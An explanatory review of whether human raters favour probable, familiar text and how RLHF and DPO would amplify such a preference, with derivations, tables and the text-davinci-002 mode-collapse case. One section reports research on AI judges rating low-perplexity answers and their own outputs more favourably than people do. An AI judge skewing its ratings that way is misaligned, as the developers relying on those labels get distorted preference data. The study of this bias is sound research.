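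Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate two of these influences. (They are not the group that studied length bias.) They write the probability of a sentence s as

p(s) = Σ p(s | m, g) p(g | m) p(m)

where the sum runs over the messages m that s could express and over whether the writer followed the grammar (g = 1) or not (g = 0). An improbable message can outweigh good grammar. GPT-2 finds "The moon emerge" more probable than "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. When two sentences had nearly the same meaning, the base models gave the grammatical one the higher probability about 80% of the time. When the researchers pooled unrelated sentences, even the best of five scores ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. Low probability is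 therefore weak evidence of bad grammar unless the meaning stays the same.

### What to control for

Raters don't see log-probabilities. Their choices can be related to probability only through features of the text that affect both.

An accurate summary is more probable given the post, and raters prefer it because it is accurate. To measure how much raters prefer text because it is typical, we should therefore control for accuracy, coverage and length.

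Ease of reading is different, because familiar wording may win votes by being easier to read. Suppose more familiar wording raises a summary's mean log-probability by 1 and its clarity by 0.5 points. If each point of clarity adds 0.8 to the log-odds of winning, and the familiar wording adds 0.1 in other ways, the total effect is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. A regression that controls for clarity would estimate only 0.1, making typicality look almost irrelevant. But a summary can also be clear because it is well organised, and a regression that omits clarity would include some of that benefit in the estimated effect of typicality. It is best to report both results, which OpenAI's coherence ratings make possible for TL;DR summaries.

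Controlling for rated accuracy can cause a similar problem. If text that is easy to read seems more accurate, the control removes part of the effect and would make the HelpSteer estimate too low. Errors in the correctness ratings could make it too high. Having other people check each claim against the source would give a better covariate.

### Why people might like familiar text

The psychological case starts with Robert Zajonc's *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). Zajonc showed people nonsense words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of strangers up to 25 times each. People guessed more favourable meanings for the words and characters they had seen more often, and they expected to like the more familiar faces better. Zajonc also found that the more favourable of two antonyms is usually the more common word, though this could be because people write more about good things.

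The basic effect is well supported. In a 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments, Robert Bornstein found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises with repetition and then falls. Ratings of GPT-2's text followed a similar pattern as the text's probability increased.

In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004), Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman argue that processing something easily feels mildly pleasant, and that people attribute the feeling to the thing itself. Repetition, symmetry, contrast and a typical form all make things easier to process. Ease can also affect judgements of truth. In a 1999 experiment by Reber and Schwarz, people were more likely to judge statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" true when they appeared in colours that were easy to read.

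Some related claims have failed to replicate. An early study suggested that a hard-to-read font helps people solve trick problems by making them think more carefully, but Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 studies and found no such benefit. These studies tested reasoning, not liking, so they don't count against the mere exposure effect.

It's unclear how far these findings apply to summaries. A photograph contains no claims for a viewer to check, whereas OpenAI's raters read the post and compared the summaries with it. The raters also hadn't seen the particular summaries before, only similar phrases. Daniel Oppenheimer's 2006 experiments are closer to the summary case. Readers judged application essays less favourably after he replaced words with longer synonyms. But synonyms from a thesaurus often fit badly, so readers may have objected to awkwardness rather than unfamiliarity.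 These studies make it plausible that people prefer familiar text, but they don't measure how strong that preference is in RLHF data.

### Correcting for common words

Rare words lower a text's probability even when they are the right words. As Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016) point out in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, "I saw a cat" and "I saw a yak" are about equally acceptable, but the first is much more probable. One of the corrections they test is the syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR):

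SLOR(s) = (log p(s) − log p_u(s)) / n

Here n is the number of words and p_u(s) is the unigram probability, which is the product of the words' overall frequencies, ignoring context.

*Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (Kann, Rothe and Filippova, 2018) illustrates this with "He is a citizen of France" and "He is a citizen of Tuvalu". Suppose "France" is one word in 10,000 of ordinary text and "Tuvalu" one in a million, and a model gives them probabilities of 1/100 and 1/10,000 at the end of this sentence. The mean log-probability of the sentence about France is then ln(100)/6 = 0.77 higher. But the context makes each name 100 times more likely than usual, so the two sentences have the same SLOR.

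The table shows correlations with human ratings, using neural language models of the time:

| Texts | What people rated | Total log-probability | Mean log-probability | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 sentences from the British National Corpus | Acceptability | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 2,500 sentences from Wikipedia | Acceptability | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 133 linguists' examples | Acceptability | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
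| 2,955 automatically shortened texts | Fluency | not given | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The first three rows are from Lau and colleagues, who introduced errors into the corpus sentences by machine-translating them into another language and back. On the first set, a single person's ratings correlated at about 0.67 with the average of other people's, so 0.53 is fairly high.

SLOR doesn't always help. On the linguists' examples, it did worse than the uncorrected total. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that it performed poorly with other models, and *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that a score with only a length penalty works better for some later models. Kann and colleagues also found a smaller gain when their model used pieces of words, as current models do. Among texts from a single system, which are the most similar to TL;DR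 pairs in which one model wrote both summaries, SLOR's correlation with fluency fell from 0.45 to between 0.26 and 0.36.

Fluency is also only one part of what raters judge. For preferences, it would be more informative to split the log-probability of a summary y of post x into three parts:

log p(y | x) = log p_u(y) + [log p(y) − log p_u(y)] + [log p(y | x) − log p(y)]

Here p(y) is the base model's probability for the summary after "TL;DR:" alone, without the post. The first part measures how common the words are. The second measures how well they go together, which includes grammar, stock phrases and conventional content. The third is the amount by which the post makes the summary more probable, so it reflects relevance, accuracy and copying. Here are two invented summaries:

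| Summary | Common words | Phrasing | Fit to the post | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −210 | +100 | +26 | −84 |
| B | −225 | +95 | +40 | −90 |

A is more probable overall, but B fits the post better. A regression could use the difference in each part as a separate predictor. If only fit to the post predicted raters' choices, the agreement between preference and probability would be poor evidence that raters prefer typical text.

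### Pairs on which two scores disagree

Another way to separate the effect of common wording from other influences is to test sentence pairs that two models rank differently, as Golan and colleagues did. One of their nine models used only the frequencies of two-word sequences. On pairs of natural sentences selected for disagreement, it was the worst at predicting which sentence people would judge more likely, and GPT-2 beat every model except one. People's sense of which sentence is more likely therefore depends on more than common word sequences.

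GPT-2 also made striking mistakes. For example, it gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a higher log-probability (−32.26) than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" (−50.72), but all ten participants who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust. Vernon Roche is a video-game character who may be more familiar to a model trained on web pages than to most people. Base-model probability measures what is typical of the training data, which can differ from what is typical for a rater.

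From the TL;DR data, one could select pairs in which one summary uses more common words and the other is more probable under the base model. Raters' choices on these pairs would show which matters more.

### Copying and the features that won votes

Copying can lead raters to prefer text that a base model finds probable, even if they have no taste for typical text. Once a summary repeats the first few words of a sentence from the post, the model can predict the rest with high confidence, so even an unusual sentence from a strange post can be very probable given that post. Raters may choose the same summary because they take copying as a sign of accuracy, as some seem to have done in OpenAI's 2019 project. A regression used to test for typicality bias should therefore control for the amount of copying.

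*DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) examined which features were associated with winning in 5,000 of OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons. GPT-4 labelled properties such as fluency and invented facts, while simple algorithms measured length, copying and word choice. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the features rather than the summaries, counting each feature found only in the winning summary as beating each feature found only in the losing one.

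| Feature of the summary | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| Serves the same purpose as the post | 0.0742 |
| Clear and unambiguous | 0.0591 |
| Same style as the post | 0.0499 |
| Fluent | 0.0428 |
| Reuses a large share of the post | 0.0395 |
| No invented facts | 0.0377 |
| Reuses long passages word for word | 0.0316 |
| Many invented facts | 0.0067 |

The ratio of two features' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other, so "fluent" would beat "many invented facts" by about 6.4 to 1. The study counts a word as complex if a tokeniser splits it into several tokens, which mostly happens to rare words. Nearly all the features for new or complex words were neither among the most favoured nor among the least, which is some evidence against the idea that these raters strongly prefer common words.

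However, the strengths don't isolate each feature's causal effect. Fluent summaries also tended to have fewer invented facts, and each win counts towards every feature that only the winner had, so the strength for "fluent" partly reflects accuracy. GPT-4 also supplied the fluency and clarity labels, so any bias it has towards probable text could affect them.

### Changing one feature at a time

Pairs of answers rewritten to differ in one feature can show whether people prefer the feature itself or whether it only occurs in better answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to 100 questions for each of five features, and three people judged each pair. In one jargon rewrite, "healthy blood pressure" becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis".

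In a sample of 2,500 existing comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one answer had any. Jargon did worse when people judged the rewritten pairs. One explanation is that jargon often appears in well-informed answers, which win because of their content. Lists won 65.5% of the existing comparisons in which only one answer had a list, and the preference for them was even stronger in the rewritten pairs.

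The comparison isn't exact, because Skywork's labels come from different sources, and raters may notice a feature more when little else differs. The researchers also didn't measure how much each rewrite changed the text's probability, so we can't estimate a typicality weight from their results.

People also favored vague answers less than the reward models did. A string of general claims such as "Exercise helps with weight" is very conventional, so this result counts against the idea that people simply prefer conventional content.

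An experiment could compare the effects of typicality and accuracy on people's preferences by using four versions of each summary, with common or rare words and with or without one factual error. For example, switching to common words might increase a summary's share of the votes by 5 percentage points, and removing the error by 30.

### Do AI judges favour probable text more than people do?

Many developers now use language models to label preference pairs, so it matters whether the models' choices match people's. On the TL;DR comparisons in *DecipherPref*, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 73% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's raters agreed with each other. But a model could agree with raters that often and still favor probable text more than they do.

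Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, compared GPT-4's ratings with human experts' ratings of 16 summaries of each of 100 news articles. They computed each summary's perplexity with another OpenAI model, then averaged the perplexities of summaries that received the same rating.

| Quality rated | GPT-4: perplexity at rating 2 → rating 5 | Experts: perplexity at rating 2 → rating 5 |
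|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 8.15 → 5.34 | 6.80 → 6.36 |
| Consistency with the article | 7.61 → 6.06 | 7.42 → 6.43 |
| Fluency | 7.45 → 6.01 | 7.71 → 6.39 |
| Relevance | 7.53 → 5.51 | 7.14 → 6.26 |

Experts also gave higher ratings to more predictable summaries, but the differences were larger for GPT-4, especially for coherence. For fluency, the differences were almost the same. Part of the gap may come from how the experts and GPT-4 used the rating scale. For example, GPT-4 was stricter about consistency, so the summaries it rated highest were a more select group.

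GPT-4's ratings also varied with the perplexity of the article. Articles whose summaries it rated 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 6.51, compared with 8.32 for articles whose summaries it rated 2. When experts rated the summaries, the averages were almost identical (7.63 and 7.67).

The study also shows a problem with using AI ratings as covariates. When GPT-4 rated several qualities in one response, its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.32 for the experts' scores. A regression using such ratings could hardly separate the two qualities.

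*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compared language models' choices between chatbot answers with people's, using 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations with human votes. It grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity under the judging model. Four of six older open models favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, as did all the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models tested. These judges had further training after pretraining, so their perplexity scores don't directly measure probability under a base model.

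Noise in the human votes may explain part of the difference. If a third of the votes were random, an answer that people really preferred 80% of the time would win only 70% of the time. A more consistent judge with the same tastes would then seem to respond more strongly to perplexity. Comparing the judge with the majority vote of several people would reduce the effect of this noise.

In *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024) subtracted human scores from AI scores and correlated the difference with the text's log-probability. For descriptions written from structured data, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2 13B. It was larger for relevance (0.43 and 0.28) than for fluency (0.26 and 0.20). This suggests that the models scored content higher partly because its wording was probable.

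They then gave GPT-3.5 eight examples on which this error was especially large, along with the correct human scores. The correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.32, while GPT-3.5's agreement with people rose from 0.48 to 0.58. GPT-3.5 may have learned other things from the examples too, but the result fits the view that favouring probable text made it a worse judge.

Perplexity doesn't fully explain which answers AI judges prefer. Wataoka and colleagues suggested that models prefer their own answers because those answers have low perplexity. But among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) still found self-preference on programming tasks, though it had almost disappeared on health questions. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference in ten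 recent judges after accounting for quality. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges comparing answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log-perplexity.

AI judges probably favour probable text more than people do, though how much more depends on the model and the task. This is another reason not to treat the UltraFeedback result as evidence about people.

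### Is a taste for familiar text a bias?

These studies can define bias in AI judges as a departure from human judgement. People's own preferences have no comparable standard, so it is less clear when a liking for familiar text counts as a bias.

On one view, raters should reward what makes a response useful. If two summaries state the same facts equally clearly, the developer learns nothing about which is more useful from a vote for the more familiar wording. And if easy text seems more likely to be true, raters may prefer a smooth summary with an error to an accurate but awkward one. Because raters see only one comparison at a time, they might also choose the conventional answer in every pair but still dislike a chatbot whose answers all sound the same.

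The opposing view is that clear, conventional prose is useful in itself. People read summaries to save effort, so a summary that takes less effort to read is better. Conventions also help readers find what they need, as when a TL;DR ends with the poster's question. On this view, any part of the HelpSteer effect that comes from clearer writing reflects a legitimate preference, not a bias.

Researchers could settle part of this dispute by giving people either the familiar or the unfamiliar version of a summary, timing their reading and testing what they understood about the post. If raters preferred the familiar version but readers understood it no better or faster, the preference would look more like a bias. If the familiar version saved readers time, raters would have good reason to choose it.

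Wording that is familiar to one reader may not be to another. *DecipherPref* notes that about 75% of OpenAI's evaluators were under 35 and that most came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Wording they find easy might be harder for other users, whose preferences are not in the training data.

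## If raters favour probable text, what does RLHF do to the model?

A model trained on people's choices can learn to favour familiar text, whether or not that preference counts as a bias. In theory, RLHF then sharpens the language model's output, making answers that were already probable more likely relative to equally good alternatives. Zhang and colleagues derived this effect and measured the raters' preference, but in different units. After conversion, the predicted sharpening is strong for answers of a few words and slight for answers of ordinary length.

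### The policy that RLHF aims for

RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Lambert derives the solution for any reward. The main steps, for a single prompt, are:

1. Write the reward and the penalty as one average over the policy's own responses: E[r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))].
2. Define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β), then dividing by the sum Z so that the probabilities add up to one: π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
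3. Solve this for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z, and substitute it into the average. The reference model cancels, leaving β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).
4. The policy has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The maximum is therefore at π = π\*.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π\* as the result of updating a belief. The reference model is the prior, and exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence in favour of each response.

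Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out when we compare two of them:

log(π\*(A) / π\*(B)) = log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) draws two conclusions from this equation. If two responses have equal rewards, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, whatever β is. If their rewards differ, a small β turns even a small difference in reward into a huge change in that ratio. A reward that is 0.1 higher multiplies the ratio by 2.7 when β = 0.1, but by more than 10⁴³ when β = 0.001.

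### Adding a preference for probable text

In the model that Zhang and colleagues propose, the reward is u(y) + α log π_ref(y), where u is the usefulness of the response and the base model is the reference. Since exp((α/β) log π_ref(y)) is the same as π_ref(y) to the power α/β, the optimum becomes

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". The 1 in the exponent comes from the KL penalty and the α/β from the raters. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the raters' preference feeds the prior back in as if it were new evidence.

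Suppose that a base model writes three equally good summaries of the crash post in the proportions 50:30:20, and that β = 0.1. With an exponent of 2, we square the shares to get 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, then divide each by their sum, 0.38. The new shares are about 65.8%, 23.7% and 10.5%.

| Typicality weight α on the total | Exponent | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
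| 0.1 | 2 | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
| 0.57 | 6.7 | 96.6% | 3.2% | 0.2% |

The preference also means that a less probable answer must be better by a wider margin before the policy writes it as often as a more probable one. If one answer is a tenth as probable as another under the reference, it must be more useful by (α + β) × ln 10 for the policy to write both equally often. With α = 0 that margin is 0.23, which means 56% of raters would choose the less probable answer on usefulness alone. With α = 0.57 it is 1.54, which corresponds to 82%.

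Zhang and colleagues compare the exponent to a lower sampling temperature, but the exponent applies to the probability of the whole text, whereas temperature is usually applied to each token separately. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) stresses this distinction, and the two methods can have opposite effects. Suppose a model starts with "The" 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely endings, and with "My" 40% of the time, always followed by the same ending. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts raises the "My" text from 40% to 82%, because it was the most probable single text, but squaring token by token lowers it to 31%, because "The" was the more probable first word.

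### The measured weight applies to the mean

Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B, but the exponent of 6.7 doesn't follow from that estimate, because they regressed the raters' choices on the mean log-probability per token. The formula for the exponent uses a weight on the total log-probability.

If the weight of 0.57 applied to total log-probability, a 200-token answer whose tokens averaged just 0.05 higher in log-probability would lead by 10 in total log-probability and 5.7 in reward. Raters would choose it 99.7% of the time. Agreement rates would then be close to 100%, but the highest that Zhang and colleagues found was about 62%.

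To convert the weight, write the mean as the total divided by the number of tokens n. A reward of α times the mean is then a reward of α/n times the total, and the exponent for texts of n tokens becomes

1 + α/(βn)

Zhang and colleagues don't make this conversion. The following exponents are calculated from their α of 0.57 and three assumed values of β:

| Length of the text | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
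|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 1.11 | 2.14 | 12.4 |
| 40 tokens | 1.01 | 1.14 | 2.43 |
| 400 tokens | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| Any length, if one ignores the units | 1.57 | 6.7 | 58 |

At β = 0.1, the shares of the three summaries would change from 50:30:20 to about 52:29:18 if each had 40 tokens, and would barely change if each had 400. The preference could matter much more for very short answers, such as names, titles or mottos. But the estimate comes from chat answers, and raters may respond differently to the wording of a five-token motto.

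The results also depend on β and on the scale of the rewards. Slocum and colleagues put the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and at the lower end the model's distribution would sharpen considerably even for 40-token summaries. The estimate of 0.57 assumes rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so a β from one project can't be combined with an α from another unless the rewards are on the same scale.

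Even with an exponent close to 1, the preference can affect some pairs of texts. In the matched HelpSteer pairs, a lead of one standard deviation (about 0.62) in mean log-probability per token multiplies the odds of winning by 1.42. With β = 0.1, training raises that factor to the tenth power, so the more probable text becomes about 33 times as frequent relative to the other, whatever their length. That is a small change if both texts have 40 tokens, because one is already about 60 billion times as probable as the other under the base model. Long answers that the base model writes about equally often have almost the same mean, so the preference barely changes their relative frequency.

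The two kinds of weight would also affect length differently. For the invented summaries of 20 and 40 tokens used earlier, a weight of 0.57 on the total makes the shorter one's reward 18 higher, while the same weight on the mean makes the longer one's reward 0.11 higher. Of the two, only a preference for a high total would therefore push a model towards short answers.

### Base and supervised models as separate factors

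The single exponent also requires the base model to be the reference. In most RLHF the reference is a supervised model, so the optimum has two separate factors:

π\*(y) ∝ π_sup(y) × π_base(y)^(α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

(If α is a weight on the mean, α/β again becomes α/(βn).) A preference for text that the base model finds probable can then make the output more varied instead of less. Suppose the base model writes the three summaries in the proportions 50:30:20, but fine-tuning has reversed them to 20:30:50. With α/β = 1, multiplying the two shares for each summary gives 10:9:10, which is almost even. If fine-tuning had left the proportions at 50:30:20, multiplying would have squared each share, which is the same as an exponent of 2.

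How much the preference sharpens a real model therefore depends on how similarly the two models rank good answers. One could estimate that similarity by sampling answers from the supervised model, selecting those of comparable quality, and comparing their log-probabilities under both models.

The supervised model's own biases remain after RLHF even if raters have no typicality bias. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* shows that they persist even if the reward represents people's preferences perfectly. In the paper's comparisons of paired responses to the same prompt, using Llama 2 7B and the 1.3-billion-parameter model OPT, the reference model usually put nearly all the probability on one response, while the reward model's preference was more moderate. Much of the imbalance between two responses can therefore come from the reference model.

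### From the formula to real training

The formula also assumes that the reward rises linearly with log-probability. If raters' liking peaks and then declines, as it did for GPT-2's continuations, the local slope of the curve replaces α. For example, if the reward is the invented curve from earlier, 6 − 2(m + 2)², where m is the mean log-probability, its slope is +4 at m = −3 and −4 at m = −1. For 40-token texts and β = 0.1, the exponent is about 2 around the first point and about 0 around the second. Training would move the model towards texts near the peak rather than the most probable text.

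Training depends on how strongly the reward model favours probable text, which may differ from how strongly raters do. If one of two equally good 40-token summaries is 5/3 as probable as the other, its predicted reward is only 0.007 higher, so raters would choose it 50.2% of the time. Detecting such a preference in a single pair would take nearly 300,000 votes. A reward model could learn it only by generalising from pairs with larger differences in probability, and small errors in its scores could easily outweigh it. But reward models can also exaggerate a preference, as the one trained on WebGPT did with its raters' mild liking for longer answers. Regressing the reward model's scores on base-model log-probability, with quality held fixed, would measure the weight that training gives to probability.

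Training may also end up far from the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number and 0 for anything else. In theory the model should have kept its original ratio of 1s to 2s, but all but one of the runs with the ordinary reward collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The reward contained no typicality bias, even though the result looks like the effect of one.

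*Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) offers a possible explanation for the narrowing. It argues that reinforcement learning is more likely to reinforce correct answers that the base model already finds probable, and that it also raises their probability by more. The larger increase can't explain the narrowing by itself, because if every correct answer gains in proportion to its original probability, the ratios between them stay the same. The narrowing has to come from the first effect, in which training never reinforces some of the rarer correct answers.

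Training can also sharpen the model less than the formula predicts. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024; not the group that rebuilt OpenAI's summary project) analyses a model whose only reward is its own total log-probability, for which the exponent is 1 + 1/β. If the two most probable answers are nearly tied, training must optimise the reward extremely precisely before the policy reliably prefers the top one. Developers who stop training early to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model would also get less sharpening.

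### Why a correlation doesn't settle the matter

The exponent depends on α, the effect of probability on reward when usefulness is held fixed. We cannot tell whether α is zero or positive from an agreement rate or a raw correlation alone.

Raters who care only about accuracy might still choose the more probable summary 60% of the time, because inaccurate summaries tend to be improbable. But two equally accurate summaries would get the same reward, so RLHF would not change the ratio of their probabilities. The trained model would write fewer improbable summaries overall only because it would make fewer mistakes.

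Raters may like probable wording even if log-probability doesn't predict their choices across the whole dataset. This could happen if the most useful summaries contain specific details that make them less probable. If an extra detail adds 0.3 to the reward through usefulness but subtracts 0.3 through less probable wording, raters will be evenly split over whether to include it. Between two summaries with the same details, they would still prefer the more probable wording, and RLHF would make the model favour that wording more strongly.

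This is why the HelpSteer regression, which holds rated correctness fixed, is more relevant to sharpening than the agreement rates on the four datasets.

A narrower range of outputs doesn't imply a positive α either, because any difference in reward can have this effect. Slocum and colleagues calculate that if the reference model finds two responses equally probable, 80% of people prefer one of them, and β = 0.1, the trained model will choose the preferred response 99.9999% of the time. If only 55% preferred it, the model would still choose it 88% of the time at β = 0.1, and nearly always at β = 0.01. The preference could be for politeness, bullet points or one of two synonyms, or even for the less probable response.

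Slocum and colleagues attribute this narrowing to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to the goal of maximising expected reward, and says the penalty only counteracts it. Both accounts are compatible with the formula. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring response. The penalty rewards variety, but with weight β, which is usually small. A larger β would preserve more variety but also keep the policy closer to the reference model.

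Slocum and colleagues therefore separate these two effects by giving variety its own weight, λ. If the reward includes typicality, measured as total log-probability, with a weight of α, the exponent on the reference model becomes (α + β)/λ. Setting λ = α + β would bring the exponent back to 1 and cancel the sharpening. But usefulness would also count for less, because its factor would become exp(u/λ) instead of exp(u/β).

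### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it inherits the same preference from the raters. It uses the expression for the reward in step 3 of the derivation. When we subtract the rewards of two responses, β log Z cancels, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)))

DPO adjusts the policy π to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under this formula. If raters choose according to u + α log π_base, and there is enough data on all responses, the best fit is the same π\* as in RLHF. With the base model as the reference, the exponent is again 1 + α/β for a preference about total log probability, or 1 + α/(βn) for one about the mean. DPO therefore produces the same sharpening as RLHF, even though it doesn't train a separate reward model.

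The calculation is different for some variants, such as SimPO, which has no reference model and uses the policy's mean log-probability per token instead of the total. A preference for a high mean would have the same units as the quantity that training adjusts, so its effect would not shrink with length in the same way.

In practice, DPO often moves away from this optimum. Lambert explains that DPO only has to widen the gap between chosen and rejected responses, and that it often lowers the probability of both. The lost probability must go to other responses, which the raters may never have judged. The trained model's responses can therefore become more or less varied for reasons that have little to do with the raters' preference for probable text.

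*ECHO* (2026), which tested models from 17 base-model lineages, found an extreme case in which preference training can make a model's generated text collapse while the model still ranks held-out pairs well. The paper traces the failure to a shift in the model's internal state that is shared by chosen and rejected responses. The shift barely changes the difference between their scores, so the training objective barely penalises it, but it can make one token more probable than those the base model would have predicted. Across runs, ranking accuracy correlated at −0.78 with an external judge's verdicts. Repetitive text from a DPO model is therefore weak evidence that its raters preferred typical text.

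### If raters preferred improbable text

A negative α would mean that raters preferred less probable text among equally useful answers, perhaps because they valued surprise in jokes or stories. The exponent would then be below 1. For the three summaries, with β = 0.1 and α applied to the total, the shares would be:

| Typicality weight α | Exponent | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
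| −0.05 | 0.5 | 41.5% | 32.2% | 26.3% |
| −0.1 | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| −0.2 | −1 | 19.4% | 32.3% | 48.4% |

At α = −β, the raters' preference exactly cancels the reference model's influence, and equally good answers become equally frequent. Below that, the answers less probable under the reference model become the more frequent ones. For 40-token texts, reaching α = −β would take a weight of −4 on the mean log-probability per token, about seven times the size of the positive weight measured on HelpSteer, so human raters are unlikely to cancel the reference model's influence by accident.

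Developers can produce it on purpose. For every answer above a quality threshold, GX-Chen and colleagues subtract β times the answer's log-probability under the reference model from its reward. This has the same effect as α = −β. When they reran the experiment with 1s and 2s using this reward, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

The quality threshold is important because there are far more possible nonsense texts than meaningful ones. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* tested an objective whose optimum doesn't depend on the reference model at all. With this objective, text from OPT had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Llama 2 7B was much less affected, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48. The paper's revised objective drops the reference model only for responses that the reference model gives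 a high enough probability, and keeps the usual penalty for the rest.

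## Does this explain why RLHF makes outputs less varied?

Raters' preference for probable text may explain part of why RLHF makes outputs less varied, but probably not most of it. Models also become less varied during training that involves no preferences, and several other explanations fit the evidence at least as well.

### The model that favoured 97

Much of the interest in this question comes from a 2022 comparison in which a user asked two OpenAI models for a random whole number from 0 to 100. The base model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. OpenAI had fine-tuned the other model, text-davinci-002, to follow instructions, and it strongly favoured 97. When asked to roll a die, text-davinci-002 gave 6 a probability of more than 73%. This concentration on a few similar responses became known as mode collapse, and people blamed it on RLHF.

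One guess at the time was that fine-tuning mostly scales up all the logits, the scores that a model converts into token probabilities. Doubling every logit squares each token's probability before renormalising, as does sampling at a temperature of 0.5. This is the token-by-token version of the sharpening that a typicality bias would produce. If the guess were right, the number that the base model gives most often should also be the fine-tuned model's most common answer, with a higher probability.

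That prediction failed for 97. Other wordings of the request made 33 or 42 the most likely number, but the ranking of the remaining numbers seemed unrelated to their ranking in davinci or in code-davinci-002, the more likely starting point for the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning had only scaled the logits, raising the temperature should also have reversed its effect. For the question "Are bugs real?", a temperature of 1.4 barely changed the stock answer, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent.

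The model also turned out not to have gone through RLHF. According to documentation from November 2022, OpenAI had trained it by supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, did go through RLHF, and it did not favor 97 in a later test. On one similar prompt, the base model gave the least varied answers of the three.

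This correction rules out reinforcement learning as the cause in that model, but the raters could still be responsible, because they decided which outputs OpenAI trained on. If they gave top marks more readily to conventional answers, supervised fine-tuning alone could have made the model's outputs less varied.

### What else could reduce variety?

If typicality bias is the cause, outputs should become less varied when training starts to use raters' choices, and the answers that remain should be those to which the base model already gave high probability. Removing the bias from the labels should then preserve much of the variety.

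The optimisation could also narrow the outputs without any such bias, because a small β turns slight differences in reward into large differences in frequency. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* gives an example in which raters split 51 to 49 between two responses. With that split, training with β = 0.01 multiplies the odds of the majority's choice by about 55.

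The paper also gives an example in which people prefer apples to oranges by 70 to 30, while a model outputs "apples" 90% of the time. With β = 1, RLHF would produce this result if the reference model already output "apples" 79% of the time. In that case, most of the imbalance existed before RLHF. An unbalanced reference model can explain why a trained model's outputs are less varied than people's preferences, but not why they are less varied than the reference model's outputs.

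GX-Chen and colleagues argue that reversing the KL divergence, which some researchers hope will preserve variety, does not reliably do so in reinforcement learning. The standard penalty averages over the policy's responses and is thought to concentrate the policy on a few of them, while the reversed version averages over the reference model's responses and is thought to make the policy cover them all. But if the penalty is weak, or if all correct answers earn the same reward, they argue that the target distribution tends to be concentrated under either version. If they are right, outputs should narrow even when the reward involves no raters, as with rewards for correct answers to mathematical problems.

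Supervised fine-tuning is another possible explanation for the loss of variety. A model's outputs will become less varied if the examples it learns from are more alike than the text the base model would write. This would happen before anyone compares two responses, and the size of the drop would depend on where the examples came from.

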